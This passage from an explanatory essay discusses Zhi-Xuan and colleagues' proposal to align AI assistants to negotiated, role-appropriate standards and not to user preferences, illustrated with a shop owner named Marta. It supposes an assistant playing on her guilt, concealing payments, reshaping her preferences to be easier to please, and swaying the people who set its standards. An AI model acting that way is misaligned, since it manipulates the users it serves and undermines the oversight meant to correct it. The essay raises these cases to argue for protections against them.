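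Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should stop using preferences as the target. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not the most basic thing to serve. They also point out that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, doesn't say which preferences are acceptable. They propose that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, and a more specialized system would follow criteria specific to its job. Different systems could follow different standards, so nobody would have to combine all of humanity's preferences into one objective.

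The standards for an assistant that gives business advice might require it to show Marta all the figures, disclose any payment from the chain and avoid playing on her guilt about her parents. It could do all this without knowing which of the 64 versions of the earlier instruction is correct. It would also have no reason to make her easier to please, as long as its developers stopped training it to raise her satisfaction.

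This approach accepts that value judgements are unavoidable and tries to make them openly. "Don't play on people's guilt" is a judgement about how to treat people that Marta can understand and object to. She would find it much harder to object to a choice of baseline inside a formula.

A preference theorist can reply that the proposal still depends on preferences, since people will negotiate for the standards they want. If an AI system has influenced the negotiators, they may agree to standards that suit the system. Someone also has to decide who has a stake, what counts as a fair negotiation and what happens if people can't agree. These choices are similar to the six in the earlier instruction, and a rule for making them would need its own justification.

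Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda and don't claim a decisive argument for it. Its main advantage is that people can stop at an agreement and still revise it later. If Marta and other shop owners find that their assistants push them to sell, they can ask for the standards to change. This works only if they can still notice the pressure and object to it, so the standards would have to protect that ability even for people who no longer cared about it.
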